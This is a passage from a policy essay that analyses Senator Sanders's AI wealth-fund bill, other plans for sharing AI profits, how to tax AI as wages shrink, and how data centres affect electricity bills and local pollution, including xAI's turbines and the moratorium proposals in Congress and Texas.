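Sanders told Roll Call that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. The best argument for this is that private shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. In the earlier liability example, that limit made them better off without a $50 million precaution that society needed. A commission that owned half the company and cared about everyone's safety would want the company to take that precaution, even though it would cost the fund $25 million.

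The bill also protects the commission's directors from lawsuits if they put public safety ahead of profit. A director could then delay a model without fear that investors would sue. Directors might also learn of alarming test results before the public does.

The commission's powers would still be limited. With exactly half the votes, it could block a shareholder resolution but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Shareholders don't usually decide when to release a model, and in many companies executives can release one without a board vote. The bill could have addressed this by requiring boards to approve the release of any frontier model.

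A worse problem is that the Act bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the "competitive conduct" of companies in the same market. This rule sensibly protects against price fixing, but an agreement to delay dangerous models might also count as coordination. The commission might therefore be unable to make the leading US laboratories slow down together, even though it would own half of each one. Coordination matters here because fear of being overtaken is a major reason none of them wants to slow down alone. An exception for safety would be easy to add.

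The commission might not stay independent either. Under the bill, the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove similarly protected members of other agencies while they challenged their dismissals. The Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders's supporters whether they want someone like Trump controlling the AI industry. They should take the question seriously, because votes that can stop a dangerous release could also force a company to help with government surveillance.

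The main objection is that a government that depends on AI profits has less reason to restrain AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect public ownership to encourage governments to weaken regulation, suppress competition and promote AI where it isn't appropriate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

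The government already has some interest in these profits, because it taxes them at 21%. If the fund also owned half of what was left, the public's share of each extra dollar of profit would be

21% + 50% × 79% = 60.5%

or nearly three times as much as now.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline wrongly gives the yearly payment as a monthly one, makes almost the opposite complaint, that there will be less money to share if the commission's directors vote against profits. Both objections have some force, because the commission can't restrain the companies often and also keep the payments high. The bill leans towards restraint, as none of the commission's five goals is to maximise the fund's value. Public pension funds, by contrast, have a legal duty to earn returns, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders criticise them for ignoring the public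 interest.

But Congress writes the safety laws, and voters elect its members. If a new law cut AI companies' value by 20%, each person's payment would fall by about $200 a year. Voters would notice the smaller payment but not any accidents the law prevented. Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would probably be harder to pass if everyone's annual payment depended on building them.

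### State-owned oil, tobacco and gambling

Governments have long owned businesses that make money from harmful products. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, though they give no data. Norway's record is mixed. The state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor and keeps offering new areas for exploration, but it has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore drilling since 1991, earlier than nearly any other country.

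Tobacco policy also varies among countries that own cigarette companies. In China, a single organisation with two names regulates tobacco and makes more than two fifths of the world's cigarettes. China has left indoor smoking bans mostly to its cities. Thailand's government also owns a cigarette manufacturer, but it banned most tobacco advertising in 1992, and in 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging.

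State lotteries in the United States advertise heavily to raise money for their governments, and federal truth-in-advertising rules don't apply to them as they do to private companies. Norway, by contrast, removed privately run slot machines in 2007, and its state gambling company later introduced machines with mandatory loss limits.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership because these countries differ in too many other ways. Still, Thailand and Norway show that a government can own a harmful business and regulate it strictly. China's experience suggests that the same people should not both sell a product and decide how dangerous it is allowed to be. S. 4825 would leave safety regulation with other agencies, but the commission and those agencies would answer to the same president.

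Schneier and Nathan Sanders would treat revenue and control separately. They favour taxing AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and having governments build public models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers are open about its training data, but which is much less capable than the leading commercial models. A public model could give people a trustworthy alternative, but it couldn't stop a private company from releasing something dangerous.

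Avi-Yonah's proposal would do more for safety. He wants the government to hold a "golden share", which gives its owner special powers over a company, such as a veto over certain decisions. The US government already has one in the steelmaker US Steel. A golden share need not pay dividends, so the government could block the release of a model without having profited from earlier ones. Congress could share the gains from AI through an ordinary tax. A president could abuse this veto too, so the law would need to limit it to serious dangers and let companies appeal to a court.

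### Other plans to share AI's gains

OpenAI has proposed its own public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, that stake is worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of its value each year would give each person about $7. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* says the plan would also involve Google, Meta and Anthropic, none of which had indicated they would take part. At the same payout rate, a 5% stake in the entire $14 trillion industry would pay only about $100 a person each year.

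President Trump likes the idea of voluntary stakes, which he describes in Axios' *Trump* (2026) as almost "a partnership with the American public". One precedent is the 9.9% stake that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) calls that stake a marked shift in US policy. The White House had published no details of any AI stakes by July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

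Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals corrupt, because companies could in effect pay the president to hold back regulation, and a later administration could cancel the stake. They don't show that anyone has made such a bargain, but OpenAI's offer became public just after the government had delayed one of the company's models. Axios notes that a stake would give officials a financial interest in whether to limit the next one. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. A small stake without votes would serve the public poorly, because it would create the conflict of interest without adding any power to stop a dangerous release.

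Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour on a large scale, many people will probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. A company tax would be fairly easy to enforce once Congress passed it. A capital gains tax is easier to avoid, because Americans owe it only when they sell their shares, and heirs usually owe no tax on gains made before they inherited the shares.

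The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise that companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will earn extreme profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it with wealth funds among the policies that economists have considered for sharing AI's gains. Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $1.5 trillion, it would owe

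20% × ($1.5 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $60 billion

which is about $7 for each person in the world. No company has ever earned even half of that threshold, so signing costs very little today. This makes the promise easier to get but also means that it may never pay anyone. Unlike the American plans, it could help people in every country.

| Plan | Who pays | When | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
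| S. 4825 | Owners of large AI companies | About 90 days after enactment, then with every share issue | The government, if the courts uphold the tax |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | OpenAI, and other laboratories if they agree | No date | The government, once it has a contract |
| President Trump's voluntary stakes | Companies that make a deal | No date | The government, under each contract |
| Amodei's taxes | AI companies, or investors who sell at a profit | If AI causes large and lasting job losses | The government, once Congress passes them |
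| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | If profits pass the threshold | Whoever the contract entitles to the money |

A company could also escape a Windfall Clause by moving its profits to a related company that had not signed. If it did become rich enough to owe money under the clause, anyone suing to enforce it would face the most powerful company in history.

### What to tax when wages shrink

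Taxing AI's gains through the existing US income tax might be simpler than public ownership, but many governments depend heavily on wages for revenue. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most OECD countries tax labour much more heavily than capital, so an economy can grow without producing the revenue that governments expect.

Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and the government collects $30,000 of it in income and payroll taxes. Her employer replaces her with an AI service that costs $40,000. The employer's profit rises by $60,000, and the government collects $12,600 of that in corporate tax at 21%. If half of the AI supplier's fee is profit, the government collects another $4,200. Output is the same, but the government gets $16,800 instead of $30,000, and it may now have to support the worker.

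*Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on the tokens that AI models process, gives a formula for the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of national income:

maximum revenue = (1−α) / (1 + ε(1−α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5 and capital receiving 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46%. If capital's share rises to 80%, the maximum falls to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%, and reaching it would require taxing wages at about 91%. US governments now collect about a quarter of national income in taxes, so at that point they could not maintain their present spending by taxing labour alone.

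*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) distinguishes two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human labour but people still do most of the consuming, so governments can rely mainly on taxing what people buy. In the second, AI systems themselves use a growing share of the economy's resources, for instance to build more AI systems, and a tax on human consumption would miss much of the economy. A shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), suggests that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

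A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage companies from investing, whereas the tax in S. 4825 would, because the fund would get half of any new money that shareholders put in. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that consumption taxes are generally regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have.

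A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they tend to spend more of what they earn, but the government can offset this by sharing out the revenue. Under a 10% tax, a household that earns $20,000 and spends it all pays $2,000, or 10% of its income, while one that earns $200,000 and spends half pays $10,000, or 5%. If the government divides the $12,000 equally between them, the poorer household gains $4,000 overall and the richer one loses $4,000. In the model from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a consumption tax reduces inequality when it pays for a basic income, but increases it when the money goes to capital investment or AI subsidies.

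Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks that the danger to the tax base is probably overstated and that governments shouldn't change their taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. The evidence so far supports this view. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of July 2026, that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labour market.

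Waiting for clear evidence is risky because AI companies may have more political power by then. Sanders has already complained that their ability to spend money against opponents in elections makes it harder to negotiate with them. Congress could pass a tax now that starts only if labour's share of national income falls by, say, five percentage points. Nobody would ever pay the tax if Long is right, but otherwise displaced workers would get support without having to persuade a future Congress to oppose the companies that replaced them.

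## Data centres: who pays for the electricity and who lives with the pollution

Taxes and public wealth funds could spread AI's profits across a country, but some of its burdens fall on particular places. The largest data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models, each use as much electricity as a city. Their neighbours may have to pay for new power lines or breathe exhaust from gas turbines. The exhaust is dangerous, but because it comes from the turbines rather than an AI system, it mainly raises a question of distributive fairness. Some politicians now want to halt data centre construction until the law deals with these problems, and Senator Sanders also wants to use the pause to make AI safer.

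### How a data centre gets into other people's bills

In much of the United States, one utility owns the local power lines, and a state regulator sets its prices. When the utility builds something, the regulator usually lets it charge its customers for the cost, plus a return for its investors, over several decades. The regulator divides that cost among classes of customer, such as households and factories, often according to how much power each class uses when demand is highest.

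Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on an upgrade that only a new data centre needs, and recovers the money over 20 years at 8% interest. The yearly charge is

$1 billion × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^−20) = about $102 million

The area has one million households, which account for half of peak demand. Other businesses account for 30% and the data centre for 20%.

| Who pays for the upgrade | Data centre pays per year | Each household pays per year |
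|---|---|---|
| All customers share it | $20 million | $51 |
| All customers share it, but the data centre never opens | Nothing | $64 |
| The data centre pays for everything | $102 million | Nothing |
| The data centre never opens, but owes 85% under a contract | $87 million | $10 |

In the first case, households pay half the cost of something they didn't need. If the developer then cancels, their bills go up again because fewer customers share the same debt. A regulator can bar a utility from recovering money it spent imprudently, but the utility will argue that the forecast looked reasonable when it started building.

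Electricity demand is hard to forecast because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record demand. About 90% came from data centres. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that regulators and companies suspect much of this demand is speculative.

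### Minimum payments and exit fees

A large-user tariff is a separate set of prices and contract terms for customers such as data centres. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, a new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The developer must also show that it can afford this and pay an exit fee if it abandons the project. After the decision, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably never serious, though a few may have moved to places with easier terms.

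A 12-year contract leaves part of the cost unpaid if the equipment takes 20 years to pay off. In the example, customers would still owe about $585 million after year 12, or $585 per household if households had to pay it all. A longer contract or a larger deposit would help. Texas asks developers in the first group it is studying to commit $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data centre. That may discourage speculators, but it would cover only a fortieth of the cost of the upgrade.

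AEP Ohio's tariff also can't protect households if data centres drive up the price of electricity itself. The company delivers power to data centres but doesn't generate it, so the tariff protects households only from paying for unused lines.

### Have data centres raised prices?

The best evidence that data centres have raised electricity costs comes from PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states, mostly between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The auction price for the year starting in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's.

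PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the results of three capacity auctions without existing and expected data centres. It attributed $23.1 billion to them, about half the total cost of securing capacity from June 2025 to May 2028. That is about $115 a year for each person in PJM's region, although businesses pay part of it directly.

Data centres were not the only cause of the increase. Old plants were closing, new ones were waiting years for a connection, and PJM had changed how it judged the reliability of gas plants. Some of the $23.1 billion also reflects data centres that PJM expected but that may never open, in which case customers will have paid for capacity those data centres never used.

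New demand can also make electricity cheaper. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota demand rose by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and real prices fell. This happens because a grid costs much the same to maintain whether or not people use all of it. If a network costs $800 million a year and one million households pay half, each pays $400. If a data centre then uses spare capacity and contributes $100 million, and households pay half of the rest, each pays $350.

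This works only while there is spare capacity, and PJM has little left at the busiest times. Data centres can free some up by using less power during those hours. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing US power systems could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25%, timed to the busiest hours. A regulator could therefore offer quick connections to data centres that agree to such cuts. A company training a model can pause for an hour more easily than one running a hospital's software.

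Another solution is for data centres to have their own power stations. That takes pressure off household bills, but it can put the pollution next to people's homes.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power the company wanted. xAI generated the rest with gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, photographed 35 of them in spring 2025, when none had an air pollution permit. It estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

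The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, a mostly Black community that freed slaves founded after the Civil War. Its residents already lived near an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station.

Evidence about air quality near the xAI site is incomplete. University of Tennessee researchers who analysed satellite data for *Time* magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. But peak levels are a poor measure of average exposure, and satellite data can't easily separate the turbines' emissions from those of nearby traffic and factories. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they were brief and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

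The county health department had let xAI run the turbines without permits because it considered them temporary. The company said it was complying with the law. In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027, and the company said their pollution controls would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. Those controls are an improvement, but residents could formally comment only after the turbines had been running for about a year.

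xAI then repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it set up 27 turbines to power its second data centre. Mississippi's regulator also treated portable turbines as exempt. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) undermined that position in January 2026, when a national rule made clear that turbines need permits under the Clean Air Act even if they are portable. The same rule relaxed the emission limits for temporary turbines. In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, and in April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the 27 it had run without a permit. Its lawyers estimate that those could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

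The EPA's reading makes the NAACP's case much stronger. But even if the NAACP won completely, people would already have breathed the exhaust, and civil penalties under the Clean Air Act go mainly to the government. A resident who developed asthma would have to bring a separate claim and prove that these turbines caused the asthma.

Residents elsewhere have had trouble getting a hearing before construction. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) refused every request to challenge three air permits for a data centre and power plant near Amarillo. Public Citizen opposes the project, so its account is partisan, but refusing to hear objections is a procedural problem even if the permits were sound.

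### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill in March 2026. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". However, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop only the construction and upgrading of data centres, so AI development could continue in existing ones.

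The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or server racks that use a lot of power, whatever the sites are used for. Builders could not start new sites and would have to abandon half-finished ones. Read literally, the ban on upgrades might prevent an operator from fitting pollution controls to its turbines.

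There is no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet all the bill's conditions and expressly end the moratorium. The conditions on AI itself are that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers
- AI companies share their wealth with the American people

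New data centres would then have to create union jobs, and could not receive subsidies, raise anyone's electricity bill or harm the environment. Affected communities could reject them.

The bill also bans exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would go much further than the existing limits on chip sales. A university in Kenya would lose access to American chips because the Kenyan parliament had not, for example, given its citizens a share of AI profits.

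In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance. Support for a moratorium has grown since then. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that in November leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium.

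### What Texas paused

Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had spent years attracting data centres to Texas. In June 2026 he asked state officials to make developers pay for the grid infrastructure they need, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid, and no project could move forward until the audit was complete. The law firm Linklaters points out that data centres already operating could continue.

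The audit's questions to developers covered subsidies, electricity, water, noise and ownership, but not workers' conditions or the safety of the models they planned to train. The governor's order also did not limit how much water a project could use. Still, the questions were overdue, since only 28 companies had replied when state agencies asked data centres about their water use earlier in the year.

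In September Abbott also told the TCEQ to stop issuing environmental permits to data centre projects until the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's water board had both completed audits. This mattered because a company with its own gas plant might not need the grid but would need an air permit. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that some construction permits still got through the TCEQ's automated system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications.

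Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, and the agency began issuing permits again. But ERCOT does not plan to report its findings until 10 December, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), so the TCEQ can't use them to decide the applications it approves before then. One of the first permits went to a 35-turbine gas plant for a data centre planned by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

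| | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Texas pause |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the US | New grid connections from August, and environmental permits from September to November |
| What ends it | New federal laws that meet every condition | Completion of the audits, though permits resumed before ERCOT had reported |
| AI safety | Federal approval of AI products before release | No condition |
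| Workers | Protection from displacement, and union jobs at new sites | No condition |
| Shared gains | AI companies' wealth shared with Americans | No condition, though developers had to disclose subsidies |
| Local consent | Communities can reject a project | No condition, though developers had to describe local effects |

Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor, who takes office on 19 January 2027, wants a stricter moratorium that would last until the legislature passes new laws. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists her conditions, which include union labour, no subsidies, no secrecy agreements and proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water. Her conditions would do more for fairness than Abbott's audit did, but neither covers AI safety.

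### Where the burdens would go

A pause on building data centres in one state does almost nothing for safety, because a company that can't build in Texas can build in Louisiana and train the same model there. The Texas pause could still help local people if officials used the time to change who pays for power lines. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate that the audit could cost developers up to $15 billion. That cost is hard to justify if the state then ignores the audit's findings.

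A national moratorium would do more for safety, for the same reason as chip controls, but the effect might take years. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could carry out one ten times as large without new buildings. Chinese companies could also keep building with Chinese chips. The bill's requirement for federal approval deals much more directly with the risk that a company will release a dangerous model, but it is only a condition for lifting the moratorium. Until Congress passes that requirement, a company could release a dangerous model trained in an existing data centre without federal approval.

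A shortage of computing power could also make access to AI less equal. If demand keeps growing while the number of chips doesn't, prices will rise, and the companies that already own data centres will profit. OpenAI could pay more for computing power, but a small hospital or a university laboratory might have to do without.

The best argument for the moratorium is that it creates political leverage. AI companies badly want more data centres, so a halt would give them a reason to accept laws on safety and shared gains that they would otherwise resist. The bill weakens this leverage by requiring so much at once. A company that would accept safety reviews might still fight a law against job displacement, since replacing labour is a large part of what it sells. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions. If the bill required only safety reviews and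 protection from higher electricity bills, Congress would be more likely to pass both.

Local vetoes give residents a say, which people in Boxtown did not have, and voters clearly want one. Mesa reports that 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November went against development. But if most towns refuse, developers will look for places that badly need the tax revenue or can't afford a legal fight. Beck (2026), in *Texas County Walks Back Data Center Ban After $100M Suit*, reports that a developer sued a rural county for more than $100 million over its moratorium, and the county retreated, though a wealthy suburb could have defended the case.

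Money might persuade more communities to accept data centres. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne, proposes a public wealth fund that would take a share of the gains when public assets such as infrastructure help AI companies grow. But a national fund would pay people who live far from a data centre as much as those who live beside its turbines. Neighbours have a stronger claim, and no payment makes it acceptable to run turbines without pollution controls.

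Regulators can address bills and pollution more precisely than a moratorium would. They can make data centres sign contracts that last until the equipment they need is paid off, and can forbid turbines from running until they have permits and working pollution controls. These rules would protect a poor neighbourhood even if it had no veto, and they would let a data centre open where it lowers everyone's bills. They would not make the models it runs safer, so Congress would still need a separate law for that.
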